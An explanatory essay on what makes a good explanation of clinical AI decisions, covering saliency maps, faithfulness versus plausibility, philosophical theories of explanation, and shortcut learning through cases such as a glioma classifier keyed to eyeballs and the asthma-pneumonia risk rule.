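# What counts as a good explanation of an AI decision in clinical medicine

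## What is being explained when a clinical AI explains itself

An AI system in clinical medicine is a computer program that estimates something about a patient from data, such as whether a scan contains a tumour, how likely a patient in intensive care is to die, or which diagnosis fits best. Some systems add an explanation to the estimate, such as a coloured patch on the scan or a ranked list of the patient's measurements. The field that studies these explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI. Much of its medical research concerns images, as do most medical AI products. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,430 authorisations of such devices by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from 1995 to 2025, including 331 in 2025. Radiology accounted for 77.5% of the authorisations from 2023 to 2025. An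 authorisation lets a company sell a device but does not mean that hospitals use it.

Each system is built around a model, a mathematical function that turns inputs into an output. For an image classifier, the input is the pixels of a scan and the output is a label, such as "cancerous" or "cancer-free". *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives an example without images: a neural network takes in the characteristics of a critical-care patient, such as age and existing conditions, and returns a predicted outcome. Each characteristic is a feature, *x*ᵢ, and the outcome is the target, *y*. Developers supply past cases with known answers rather than writing down the rule that connects the features to the target, and a training algorithm adjusts the function's internal numbers, its parameters *θ*, until *f*_θ(*x*) comes close to *y*. They want the function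 to be accurate for patients who were not in the training data as well.

A developer can inspect every parameter of a model and still not understand its output. *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Holm, 2023) describes deep neural networks, which are among the most accurate models, as black boxes because they are too complex for a human to comprehend why an input led to an output. Opacity also depends on who is trying to understand the model. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the developer who cannot follow the computation from the physician who can find no medical idea behind it.

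One way around the problem is to use an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow from input to output. Medicine has long had such models. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) gives the example of scoring systems that a physician can work out by hand, and concedes that such simple models may lose accuracy on complex data. The alternative is a post hoc explanation, in which developers keep the opaque model and apply a separate method to explain its output. The calculation behind a hand-worked score is itself the explanation, whereas a post hoc account is separate from the model and may not match it. Afroogh and colleagues point out that if the match were complete, the original model would no longer count as a black box.

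Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation describes a model's overall behaviour, while a local explanation concerns one output. In the critical-care example, a global method gives age a single importance score, while a local method gives it a different score for each patient. Both methods are forms of feature attribution, which scores how much each input feature contributes to the output. For images, feature attribution usually produces a saliency map, a heatmap of the regions to which the output is most sensitive. A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input that would have produced a different output. Language models can also produce a chain of thought, the step-by-step text that they write before answering.

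### Two brain scans, two correct labels

*MRxaI* (Blake, Chockler and colleagues, 2023) uses MRI scans of 110 patients with low-grade glioma, a type of brain tumour. A radiologist had outlined any visible tumour in the scans' 3,929 two-dimensional slices. The group's neural network classified slices as "tumour" or "no tumour", with a test accuracy of about 91%. *Explaining AI with the help of philosophy* (Chen, 2024) describes how a hospital could use such a classifier to send scans labelled "tumour" straight to a physician, while the rest might wait a couple of days.

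Blake and colleagues then ran several post hoc tools on the slices that the classifier had correctly labelled as tumours. One of the tools, ReX, searches for a small part of the image that is enough by itself to produce the same label. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI*, an article from a British research hub on causality in healthcare AI, shows two of ReX's results. In one slice, the region that ReX marks coincides fairly well with the tumour. In the other, which the classifier also labelled correctly, ReX marks the eyeball.

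Blake and colleagues suspect that the classifier responds to eyeballs because they have sharp changes in brightness, as gliomas do. If so, the classifier is using a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. The problem is common enough in brain imaging that developers routinely remove the eyes and skull from the images digitally before training, a step called skull stripping.

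CHAI concludes that the model was using the eyeball and not the tumour. The evidence shows only that the eyeball region was sufficient for the label when ReX masked the rest of the slice. The tumour region might also have been sufficient. Blake and colleagues kept only slices with tumours for their comparison, so the comparison doesn't show how often a healthy slice through the eyes would cause a false alarm. Still, a classifier that labels an eyeball alone "tumour" has not learned what a radiologist means by the word.

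### Three questions about a coloured patch

A clinician who receives the eyeball scan, its correct label and its coloured patch has three separate things to ask.

An explanation of a clinical AI can address whether the model does what its users think it does. They may think it detects tumours when, on a given slice, it may be detecting edges. A correct label doesn't rule this out, because a model that relies on a shortcut also gives correct labels while the shortcut works. The concern is robustness, meaning that the model's performance holds when something specified changes, such as the hospital, the scanner or the patient group. *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine* (Boge and Mosig, 2024) discusses a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise images from an emergency-room X-ray machine, a cue that other hospitals' images would lack.

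Readers of an explanation can easily confuse its faithfulness with its plausibility. Faithfulness is how closely the explanation reflects what produced the output. Plausibility is how right it looks to a human reader, whether or not it is faithful. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) credits the distinction to Jacovi and Goldberg, who argue that only faithfulness can be assessed without human judgement. The patch on the tumour is plausible and the patch on the eyeball is not, but that does not show which patch is faithful.

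In the same brain-scan study, RISE, a tool that hides random parts of an image and records how the output changes, often marked the front of the head, even in slices with no eyes in them. Blake and colleagues traced this to the tool's random masks, which almost never covered that area. The area therefore stayed visible in the masked images that kept their tumour label, and RISE scored it as important. Two tools can thus mark much the same place, one because of the model and the other because of its own sampling, and a clinician who sees only the heatmap cannot tell which is the cause. The group expected the pattern to change with a different random seed, which would mean the explanation lacked stability. A stable explanation stays nearly the same when the input, the seed or the method's settings change slightly.

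Blake and colleagues ranked the tools mainly by how well each marked region matched the radiologist's outline. One such measure, the Dice coefficient, runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (perfect overlap). ReX averaged 0.42 and RISE 0.10. This scoring tests plausibility, so a tool that correctly revealed a classifier's dependence on eyeballs would score lower.

One test of an explanation is whether it helps at the point where a clinician decides. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following the model when its judgement is better than the clinician's and not following it when it is worse. Chen reports the hope that a marked tumour will let physicians diagnose much faster. Blake and colleagues compared the tools with outlines, not with physicians' decisions, so their scores don't show whether the tools help physicians decide.

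### How the answers come apart

A sound model can have a misleading explanation. Haufe and colleagues prove this with a model that makes no errors. Suppose the model predicts a target *y* from two features. One is a nuisance quantity *x*₂ that is statistically independent of *y*, and the other is *x*₁ = *y* − *x*₂. The best linear model gives each feature a weight of 1, because *x*₁ + *x*₂ = *y*. Gradient-based attribution methods return exactly these weights for a linear model, so *x*₂ appears as important as *x*₁, although on its own it carries no information about the target.

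A suppressor variable is a feature that improves a model's predictions even though it is unrelated to the outcome. Age can be one in ordinary clinical data. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure varies with age, a good model corrects for age, and age then receives a high importance score. A physician could mistake age for a risk factor. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) warns that a doctor who knows age is unrelated to the disease could also wrongly dismiss the model. The score is faithful to the model in this example, but the physician misreads it.

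In other cases the explanation changes while the model's performance stays stable. In *Evaluating Explainability*, FDA scientists Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) applied two heatmap methods to a lesion detector for mammograms, using 150 synthetic images. When they varied the radiation dose and rotated the images, the detector's accuracy stayed stable but the heatmaps changed markedly. One of the rotations was large, at 50 degrees, but the dose result is harder to excuse because doses vary in practice.

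An accurate model can still be unsound, though, so a strange explanation can be hard to judge. Navaratnarajah, Martin and colleagues (*3D ReX*, 2025) trained a classifier on brain MRI scans of 1,236 people to separate stroke patients from healthy controls. It reached 97% accuracy on 124 held-out scans. To explain its decisions, they masked parts of each scan and checked whether the label stayed the same. When they masked with zeros, the explanation highlighted an area on or near the stroke lesion. Masking with patches from a healthy brain highlighted a different area, and masking with an average brightness gave a result they could not interpret.

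The results do not show whether this is a good model with an unreliable explanation. The stroke scans came from one public dataset and the healthy scans from another, so the classifier may partly have learned to tell the datasets apart, even though the group aligned the scans and stripped the skulls to reduce such differences. In that case, an explanation that points away from the lesion could be faithful. The group asks for larger experiments.

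An explanation can also be faithful to a bad model, and such explanations are among the most useful. Lago and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates sick from healthy patients by using patient information in the image background. A heatmap highlighting this information would look absurd next to a tumour outline, but it would be faithful and would expose the classifier's reliance on the background. Yet their proposed evaluation sequence checks plausibility before faithfulness and screens out methods that fail, so it could discard the method that found the fault. Written explanations carry the opposite risk, because they tend to read well and can seem plausible without being faithful. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found clinical language models reaching correct answers while citing reasons that had little effect on those answers.

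Finally, a faithful explanation of a sound model may still not help a clinician decide. Afroogh and colleagues describe radiologists who have found a lesion on a mammogram and must decide whether to biopsy it. A high-quality saliency map only highlights the lesion they have already found. They need to narrow the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could account for the patient's findings, and the map doesn't rule any of them out. A heatmap shows which area mattered but not what about that area mattered, which Holm calls the interpretability gap. Clinicians are likely to fill this gap with whatever they themselves would have looked for. The same map might well help a radiologist who had missed the lesion, so an explanation's usefulness depends as much on the task as on the explanation itself.

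### Explaining the model and explaining the illness

Everything described so far explains a model. Boge and Mosig use scurvy to illustrate a different kind of explanation, that of an illness. In the eighteenth century James Lind showed in a trial that lemons cured scurvy, but nobody could say why lemon juice stopped working after boiling, or why guinea pigs got the disease and rats did not. The discovery of vitamin C, and later of its role in making collagen, answered such questions. That explanation is about bodies and does not depend on a model.

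Afroogh and colleagues argue that XAI by default explains the model, not the world. CHAI shows how easily a clinician can confuse the two. An AI system flags a patient as at risk of sepsis, and an explanation tool ranks low blood pressure as the leading factor. The ranking supports only the claim that the low reading contributed to the model's risk score. A clinician would naturally read it as a sign that sepsis has lowered the patient's blood pressure and that urgent treatment is needed, which may be true but does not follow from the ranking.

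The difference matters most when someone wants to intervene. A counterfactual explanation for the same patient might be that the model would have returned a low risk if the patient's blood pressure had been normal. A drug that raised the patient's blood pressure could lower the score without treating the infection. Haufe and colleagues make the general point that changing a feature can alter a model's output without altering the condition the model predicts.

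Causal methods such as ReX also explain the classifier rather than the world. ReX's result for the eyeball scan is the causal claim that the eyeball region is enough to make the classifier return "tumour". *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) applies the same caution to models with an explicit causal structure, since that structure need not correspond to causes in the world.

If a model has learned relations that hold in patients, an explanation of the model is also evidence about patients. Uncertainty about how the model connects to the phenomenon is an obstacle to this inference. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) uses Sullivan's term for it, link uncertainty. Sullivan argues that people can learn about the world from such models as long as they can assess that connection. In philosophy, epistemic warrant is what entitles a person to believe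 or act on a claim. A faithful explanation gives warrant for a claim about the model, but a claim about the patient needs further support from physiology, trials or tests on the patient.

How much support is enough depends on what a physician needs, which is often less than an account of the underlying mechanism. *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems* argues that in daily work an explanation is sufficient if it justifies acting or not acting, because nobody could practise if they had to work out the mechanism every time. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, find the literature divided over whether explanations in medicine must meet scientific and causal standards or whether good performance may be enough.

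## What philosophers require of a good medical explanation

For at least a century, philosophers have debated what makes an explanation good, mostly with the natural sciences in mind. People who build explanation tools for AI have drawn little on that debate. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024) found no earlier attempt to connect the two fields systematically. Philosophers have not agreed on one standard, and this matters in medicine because the same heatmap can meet one standard and fail another.

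### Why this diagnosis rather than another

Many philosophers accept that an explanation answers a question of the form "why this rather than that?", a view Bas van Fraassen and Peter Lipton both defended. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, retells Lipton's story of asking his three-year-old son why he had thrown his food on the floor. The boy said he was full. That explained why he threw the food rather than eating it, but Lipton wanted to know why he threw it rather than leaving it on his plate. Philosophers call the alternative the questioner has in mind the foil.

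The case for contrasts is that any event has too many causes to list, and a foil narrows them down. The candidate conditions in a differential diagnosis work like foils. A white patch on a chest X-ray may explain why a physician suspects pneumonia rather than healthy lungs, but it does much less to explain why the physician suspects pneumonia rather than heart failure, which can also produce white patches. Buijsman points out that current explanation tools give users no way to choose a foil.

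The main objection is that a contrast makes the question more precise but doesn't determine what counts as a right answer. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon made it against van Fraassen, using the example of astrology, which can supply an answer to almost any why-question. The natural reply is to keep the contrast and add an account of what a right answer contains, which most of the rival standards provide.

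### Causes, mechanisms and statistics

For James Woodward, an explanation must show what would change the outcome. In Buijsman's account of Woodward's definition, an explanation of the fact that an outcome *Y* has the value *y* consists of a statement that some variable *X* has the value *x*, and a rule *G* that connects changes in *X* with changes in *Y*. The explanation must be at least approximately true. The rule must give *y* when someone sets *X* to *x*, and must correctly give a different outcome, *y*′, for at least one other setting, *x*′. Whoever sets *X* must not affect *Y* by any other route. A blinded, randomised drug trial comes close to this ideal, because chance decides who gets the drug and affects recovery only through the drug.

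This account, known as interventionism, explains why some calculations are not explanations. The height of a flagpole explains the length of its shadow but not the reverse, although anyone who knows the sun's position can calculate either from the other. Physicians have a further reason to care about this difference, because they want to know what to change. A counterfactual explanation from an AI tool provides less than Woodward requires, because it gives one changed input and the resulting output but no rule that covers both the actual case and a range of others.

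Illness rarely follows a firm rule. Most smokers never develop lung cancer, so we can't derive a particular patient's outcome from a rule about smoking. Kenneth Schaffner's work on biomedicine, which Mattioli and Pelillo review, suggests that a cause that only raises the probability of a disease can still explain it, as long as it reflects a real tendency that can guide treatment and not just a correlation.

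Russo and Williamson (2007) argue in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* that the health sciences need both statistical evidence that a cause and effect go together and evidence of a physical mechanism that links them to tell a tendency from a correlation. They argue that each kind of evidence makes up for a weakness in the other. Two things can go together because of a third factor, and a convincing mechanism may turn out to make no difference to patients. Their standard is for establishing causal claims, but it also applies to any explanation that cites a cause.

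Critics reply that researchers often establish causes without knowing the mechanism. *Inferring causation in epidemiology* (2011) calls this the black box stance, the view that epidemiologists can and should draw causal conclusions from their data without worrying about the underlying mechanism. Lind's scurvy trial seems to support the critics. Defenders can answer that the thesis requires evidence that some mechanism exists, not a full description of it. They can also point out that the trial gave no reason to expect boiled lemon juice to fail.

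Paul Thagard sets a broader standard, holding that an explanation of a disease is a network of causes applied to a particular patient. Metapsychology's review of *How Scientists Explain Disease* illustrates this view with stomach ulcers. Bacteria cause many ulcers, but most people who carry the bacteria never develop one, so the bacteria are only part of the reason a particular patient has an ulcer. A network can include the other factors and show how they interact. It also shows more than one place to intervene, an advantage that the philosopher Ren Zong Qiu claims for a similar idea, the "web of causation".

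A complete network could be too complicated to use. Mattioli and Pelillo also discuss the epidemiologist Staffan Norell, who warns that elaborate explanations can obscure more than they clarify. The reply is that a physician needs to cite only the part of the network that is relevant to the task. In emergency care that is the nearest cause that someone can change, while in preventive medicine it may be the patient's diet or genes.

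### A classification is not an explanation

Durán (2021), in *Dissecting scientific explanation in AI (sXAI)*, applies the standards of scientific explanation to medical AI. A scientific explanation has three parts: the thing to explain (the explanandum), the thing that explains it (the explanans), and a relation that connects them. Durán complains that people have long treated classifications as explanations. On Durán's view, when a system labels a mole "malignant", the label itself needs explaining, and a confidence score does not explain it.

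*Explainable Medical AI* (2025) makes a related distinction between how-explanations and why-explanations. It finds that technical researchers and philosophers have focused more on how-explanations than on explaining why an algorithm judges a mole malignant or recommends a particular dose. According to Buijsman, Durán wants explanations in healthcare to connect an algorithm's outputs with scientific theories of the subject. A physician could then check an output against existing medical knowledge. Boge and Mosig have a similar aim in requiring that explanations be testable.

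The standard is hard to meet where no good theory exists, and developers often turn to machine learning because no such theory exists. London objects more generally that medicine already relies on treatments that nobody can fully explain. Durán's position can accommodate some of these objections because it separates scientific explanation from other forms of explainable AI, does not favor any one theory of explanation, and includes the audience and the context among the things to study. A hospital could therefore use a heatmap for some other purpose without calling it a scientific explanation.

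### Explanatory pragmatism

Pragmatists hold that which explanation is best depends on who is asking and for what purpose. Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, give the example of asking why a cheetah can run at 120 km/h. A physiologist could correctly answer by describing its muscles, an ecologist by describing the fast prey it hunts, and an evolutionary biologist by describing the series of species from which it descends.

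Nyrup and Robinson treat explaining as an act of communication that aims at understanding, and understanding as the ability to draw useful inferences. We would hesitate to say that someone who knows many facts about computers understands them if they cannot work out why one has stopped. Páez similarly argues in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that explanation has no clear goal until we say what understanding is. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) also define understanding in terms of human abilities in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*.

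Under this definition, a phenomenon *P*, such as a model or a single prediction, is explainable in a context *C* to the extent that an explainer *S* can give an audience *A* the information *A* needs to draw certain inferences about *P*. These are the inferences that serve the purposes at stake in *C*. The explainer may be a person or a program.

The people discussing whether the system is explainable set the context, and they need not be the audience. If a hospital's safety committee asks whether its radiologists could catch the classifier's errors, catching errors is the purpose that counts. It makes no difference that the radiologists are happy with their heatmaps. Nyrup and Robinson turn the definition into four questions for anyone who claims that a system is or is not explainable:

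1. Who needs the explanation, and for what purpose?
2. What inferences must they be able to draw to achieve that purpose?
3. What information do they need to draw those inferences well?
4. Who will supply the information?

An explanation can fail because its supplier keeps something secret, because the audience lacks technical training, or because the model is too complex to reason about. Nyrup and Robinson illustrate two less obvious failures that a simpler rule would not fix. They imagine a system that predicts traffic jams from camera images, using the simple rule that activity in a certain group of pixels makes a jam at one junction more likely. If the pixels are scattered across several cameras, the rule doesn't correspond to anything a traffic planner has a concept for. If they show a car park on the other side of the city, the planner knows what they show but not why it should matter.

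### One model, three purposes

Nyrup and Robinson test their account on a model that predicts whether patients with disorders of consciousness after a brain injury will recover within 12 months. Song and colleagues developed the model at a military hospital in Beijing, which used it in daily work. It was 88% accurate on external data, some of it from a hospital in Guangzhou. Doctors had scored eight patients who later regained consciousness below 7 on a 23-point scale, low enough for their families to legally withdraw life support. The model correctly predicted recovery for seven of them.

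Song's team had some reason to describe the model as having good interpretability, because it is a linear function of only nine features: the cause of the injury, the patient's age, the duration of the condition, and measurements of brain activity from functional MRI scans. Neuroscientists know the brain areas involved, and earlier studies had linked some of them to consciousness.

Nyrup and Robinson judge the model highly explainable for researchers who want to build on the result, because these researchers can read off each correlation and compare it with earlier studies.

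A physician who must decide whether to use the model at a new hospital is in a weaker position. If the hospital's patients differ from those in Beijing and Guangzhou, and new tests would take time and money, the physician has to judge from the explanation alone whether the model's correlations will hold. One of the model's most important predictors is activity in the default mode network, a set of brain regions most active at rest. Childhood poverty, depression, antidepressants and inflammation can all affect this activity. If these factors are more common at the new hospital, the predictions may fail, and neuroscientists do not yet know whether they will. Nyrup and Robinson conclude that the model is only partly explainable for this purpose.

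A physician at the bedside has a different problem, combining the prediction with other evidence. Suppose a blood test detects an enzyme that correlates with recovery. One patient gets a score of 18 from the model but tests negative, while another gets 13 and tests positive, and the physician must decide which of them should have priority for treatment. A positive test adds little if the enzyme comes from the same brain activity that the model measures, but it may add a lot if the enzyme comes from a separate process. The physician can't tell from the model's formula which is true, so the model is not fully explainable for this purpose either.

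The formula is the same in all three cases and is fully visible. The physicians lack knowledge about the brain, which no explanation tool could extract from the model. This is a strong point in favour of pragmatism, because under a standard based only on the model, it would have passed for every purpose.

Nyrup and Robinson also suspect that some of the missing knowledge comes only with practice. They cite a hospital that trained two nurses to monitor a sepsis model's outputs and translate them for the specialists treating each patient. The clinicians there wanted to know what data the model used, how its developers had validated it and which decisions it was meant to support. They did not want it to explain the cause of the sepsis, since the treatment would be the same whatever the cause.

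### A false explanation that works

A standard based on usefulness can count a falsehood as a good explanation. Nyrup and Robinson consider a model that predicts that a patient will not come out of a coma, and relatives who ask why. Suppose the only purpose is to help the relatives tell a coherent story about the illness, true or not. If they believe in astrology, the position of the stars would be a good explanation by the definition. Nyrup and Robinson accept this result but answer that the purpose is rarely so narrow, since relatives usually want a true story and medical ethics requires truthful information.

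A sepsis model might respond mainly to how often staff have ordered blood tests, while an explanation tool wrongly gives low blood pressure as the reason for the model's prediction. Suppose the clinician then examines the patient, finds sepsis and gives antibiotics in time. The explanation fails Woodward's definition because it isn't even approximately true, but a pragmatist whose only purpose is to treat this patient has to call it good.

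The best pragmatist reply is that the explanation is bad for the purpose of appropriate reliance because it can mislead clinicians about future patients. A clinician who believes it will tend to trust false alarms in patients with low blood pressure and dismiss correct alerts in patients with normal blood pressure. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that convincing but poorly chosen explanations can lead people to follow flawed outputs, and that unfaithful ones can make them distrust good outputs.

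This reply works only if the false belief eventually causes mistakes. If a hospital found that a false explanation improved decisions for every kind of patient, a pragmatist could object only by naming another purpose, such as honesty or finding faults in the model. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, describes one such purpose. A bank that refuses a loan owes the applicant the reasons that actually led to the refusal. Nyrup and Robinson think it is an advantage that such disputes become openly about purposes, but their definition alone cannot rule out a false explanation that is useful.

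### When a simplification deceives

Some falsehoods are normal in science. The ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, relates the pressure, volume, temperature and amount of a gas. It treats gas molecules as if they did not interact, which is false, yet students who learn it understand gases better. Philosophers call such a deliberate distortion an idealisation. Nearly all post hoc explanations simplify the model they describe, so it matters whether they are idealisations.

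Fleisher uses the idea to answer what he calls the rationalization objection. Babic and colleagues, among others, hold that post hoc methods produce only "ersatz understanding". Fleisher restates their case as an argument with three premises:

1. The simple model that provides the explanation does not compute the same function as the original model.
2. It sometimes gives different outputs from the original.
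3. A model with both of these defects probably provides no significant understanding of the original.

Fleisher accepts the first two premises but rejects the third, because the ideal gas law has both defects when applied to real gases. His main example is LIME, a feature attribution method that approximates a complex model with a simple linear one for inputs close to the case being explained. He looks for three signs that a distortion is an idealisation rather than just an error. It makes the model simple enough to understand, it shows which factors make no difference by setting them to zero, and it focuses attention on the pattern the user cares about.

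These signs do not prove much on their own, because a badly wrong explanation can also be simple and focused. Fleisher grants this about simplicity, and says that an explanation also needs the ordinary virtues of a scientific model, such as accurate predictions. He concedes that current methods may often lack them. LIME and SHAP, another attribution method, can pick out different features as most important for the same output. Fleisher argues that good post hoc explanations are possible, but he does not defend the ones that hospitals have now.

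Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, looks for a way to tell good simplifications from bad ones. She compares the ideal gas law with a 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads travelled only 5 km, but let nitrogen from farms travel much further. It therefore attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the modellers later removed the simplification. Both models contain falsehoods, but those in the gas law hardly affect its results at low pressure and high temperature, whereas the false assumption in the nitrogen model did affect the result.

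Sullivan turns this difference into a test that she calls elimination. Let *b* be the original model, *X* all the features of the input, and *I* the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant. Then for every subset *Y* of *I*:

*b*(*X* − *Y*) = *b*(*X*)

Removing any supposedly irrelevant feature must leave the output unchanged. She knows of no experimental test that captures this rule and doubts that LIME and SHAP reliably satisfy it, because researchers have built models so that neither method detects their most important feature.

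ReX, the tool that marked an eyeball in the brain scan, comes close to meeting the rule, but it only tests removing all the unmarked pixels together, not every smaller group of them. What counts as removing a pixel is also not obvious. With the stroke scans, the explanation changed depending on what filled the masked areas.

Even if an explanation passes the test, Sullivan would still require its distortion to suit its purpose. Someone who wants to understand a model can ignore how blood pressure and infection affect each other in the body if the model ignores it too, but someone who wants to know what to change in the patient cannot. Readers must also know that the explanation is a simplification. Physicists know that the ideal gas law breaks down at high pressure, but few clinicians know where a LIME explanation breaks down, so even an accurate idealisation can mislead them.

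### Three principles for medical AI

Mattioli and Pelillo draw on this literature to propose three principles. First, an explanation should support intervention, meaning it should track what would happen if someone changed something. Second, it should fit its audience. Physicians need causal and probabilistic detail, patients need a clear account in everyday language, and regulators need evidence they can audit. Third, developers should explicitly test whether the explanation leads to justified trust, because neither high accuracy nor user satisfaction shows that it does.

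The principle about trust depends on a distinction between trust and reliance. People rely on a machine because it has worked before. Patients who trust a physician accept a risk while they are vulnerable, and the physician has a duty to act in their interest. A physician who follows an opaque system may be unable to justify that trust. Those who think accuracy is enough to justify trust, such as Durán and Jongsma, would dispute this.

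Mattioli and Pelillo do not apply the principle about intervention to every case. They allow that feature attribution may be enough for communicating a risk. Their favourable example is a pneumonia detector that generates minimally altered chest X-rays for which it would have given a different diagnosis. The example is weaker than they suggest, because an altered X-ray shows what would change the detector's output, not what would cure the patient. The developers measured trust separately from satisfaction, but their study involved non-experts, so it provides little evidence about physicians. Mattioli and Pelillo acknowledge that they have not yet evaluated existing methods systematically.

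### One heatmap, eight verdicts

Mattioli and Pelillo give an unfavourable example too, a breast cancer classifier that comes with heatmaps from a method called Grad-CAM++. Suppose that it labels a mammogram "malignant" and that the heatmap highlights a lesion. The standards then give these verdicts:

| Standard | What the heatmap would have to provide | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive question | A reason for "malignant" rather than "benign" | Fails: both kinds of lesion have a location |
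| Woodward's interventionism | A rule for how the outcome would change | Fails: it marks a place but gives no rule |
| Two kinds of evidence | Statistics and a mechanism linking the marked tissue to cancer | Fails: it provides neither |
| Thagard's networks | The causes of this patient's disease and how they interact | Fails |
| Durán's scientific explanation | Something that explains the label, and the relation between them | Incomplete: the relation is missing |
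| Explanatory pragmatism | Information that serves a stated purpose | Depends on the purpose |
| Sullivan's elimination rule | The same label after removal of any unmarked tissue | Unknown until someone tests it |
| Mattioli and Pelillo's principles | Support for intervention, fit to the audience, tested trust | Fails all three |

Nyrup and Robinson's pragmatism and Mattioli and Pelillo's principles differ most clearly over the heatmap. Mattioli and Pelillo reject it without specifying a task, arguing that it gives physicians a correlation at best. Under Nyrup and Robinson's definition, no one can judge the heatmap until someone names the task. It could be a good explanation for a radiologist who had overlooked the lesion and a poor one for a radiologist deciding whether to biopsy it.

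Even a perfect heatmap would not meet the standards that concern the causes of disease, because it describes the classifier rather than the disease. The elimination rule concerns only the classifier, so a developer could test by experiment whether a heatmap meets it. A heatmap that met the rule would still not explain why the classifier's output was "malignant" rather than "benign".

A heatmap that highlighted a printed marker in the corner of the mammogram would also fail the causal standards. A pragmatist could still call it a good explanation for a developer checking whether the model relies on shortcuts, if the heatmap is faithful to the model.

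## Does the model do what we think it does

People who adopt a diagnostic model usually believe that it responds to signs of disease and that it will perform as well in their hospital as it did in the published test. It often performs worse because it was responding to something other than disease. A heatmap can hint at this problem, as it did with the classifier that responded to an eyeball, but developers can also test the model directly, without explaining any of its outputs.

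### Performance that holds under a named change

People call a coffee machine robust without saying what it withstands. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, argue that for a machine-learning model the word means little until someone fills in four blanks. The target is what should stay steady, such as the model's accuracy. The modifier is what changes, such as the X-ray machine. The domain is the range of changes under consideration, and the tolerance is how far the target may move. In symbols, a target *T* is robust to a modifier *M* if, for every setting *m* in the domain *D*,

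*d*(*T*, *T* | do(*M* = *m*)) ≤ *α*

Here *d* measures the distance between the target's original value and its value after the change, *α* is the tolerance, and "do" means setting the modifier to *m*. The idea comes from Woodward's interventionism. It requires only that the target would stay steady if someone made the change, even if nobody does.

A hospital could require that accuracy fall by no more than five percentage points on any of the four makes of scanner it owns. A model that passes may still fail on a fifth make, or on children. Freiesleben and Grote think it makes little sense to ask for robustness to everything, because performance always drops under some conditions. They would also tolerate a much larger drop in a filter for emails from fraudulent academic publishers than in a model that supports clinical decisions.

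A classifier that guessed at random would satisfy the inequality, since it is equally bad in every hospital. Freiesleben and Grote therefore treat good performance on new cases from the training conditions as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. One of their examples is a model for diabetic eye disease that matched certified ophthalmologists during development but could not grade many of the images from Thai clinics, because staff had taken them in poor light.

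### How a ward marker passes for pneumonia

The eye-disease model's failure was visible, but a shortcut is harder to notice because a model using one keeps producing confident labels. Suppose a hospital has X-rays of 100 patients with pneumonia and 100 without. One ward treats most of the pneumonia patients, and its technicians place a small metal marker at the edge of each film. The marker appears on 90 of the pneumonia films and 10 of the others.

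The training algorithm adjusts the model to reduce its errors, but the data don't show which part of a film is medically relevant. Suppose the model could label 80% of the films correctly from faint shadows in the lungs. The rule "marker means pneumonia" correctly labels 90 sick patients and 90 healthy ones, or 90% of the 200. The marker is also easier to detect than a shadow, so training favours it.

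Developers then test the model on films they held back. These come from the same hospital, so the marker is again on about 90% of the pneumonia films and 10% of the others, and the model again scores about 90%. This internal test shows that the model has not just memorised its training films. But it can't show whether the model is detecting pneumonia or the marker, because the two usually appear together in this hospital.

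A second hospital puts the marker on 30% of its films, whether or not the patient is sick. The rule now labels 30 of 100 sick patients and 70 of 100 healthy ones correctly, which is 100 of 200, or 50%. Any other share gives the same result, because each additional sick patient labeled correctly is offset by a healthy one labeled incorrectly. If a third hospital reversed the first hospital's proportions and marked mostly healthy patients, the rule's accuracy would fall to 10%.

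Real classifiers usually combine a shortcut with some genuine signs of disease, so they lose only part of their performance when the shortcut fails. Real hospitals have far fewer sick patients than healthy ones, which makes accuracy misleading. If 1% of patients have pneumonia, a program that calls everyone healthy is 99% accurate. Researchers often report the AUC instead, which is the probability that the model gives a random sick patient a higher score than a random healthy one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The marker rule has an AUC of 0.9 in the first hospital and 0.5 in the second, however rare the disease is.

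Models outside medicine can also fail to do what we think they do. *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (2026) gives the example of an image model that has learned that grass predicts cows.

### Asthma as protection

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known medical case, a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which uses a simple weighted sum of the patient's features.

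The project also tried a less accurate system that learned readable rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because these patients usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide on admission would have sent some of them home without the care that lowered their risk.

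The team chose logistic regression over the neural networks for use on patients. They had not read the asthma rule out of the networks, but inferred that the networks must have learned it because the rule-based system had. Caruana and colleagues stress that this problem was fixable, for example by retraining the networks without asthmatic patients. They were worried about patterns nobody had found. Pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment, and a network could have learned that pregnancy was protective.

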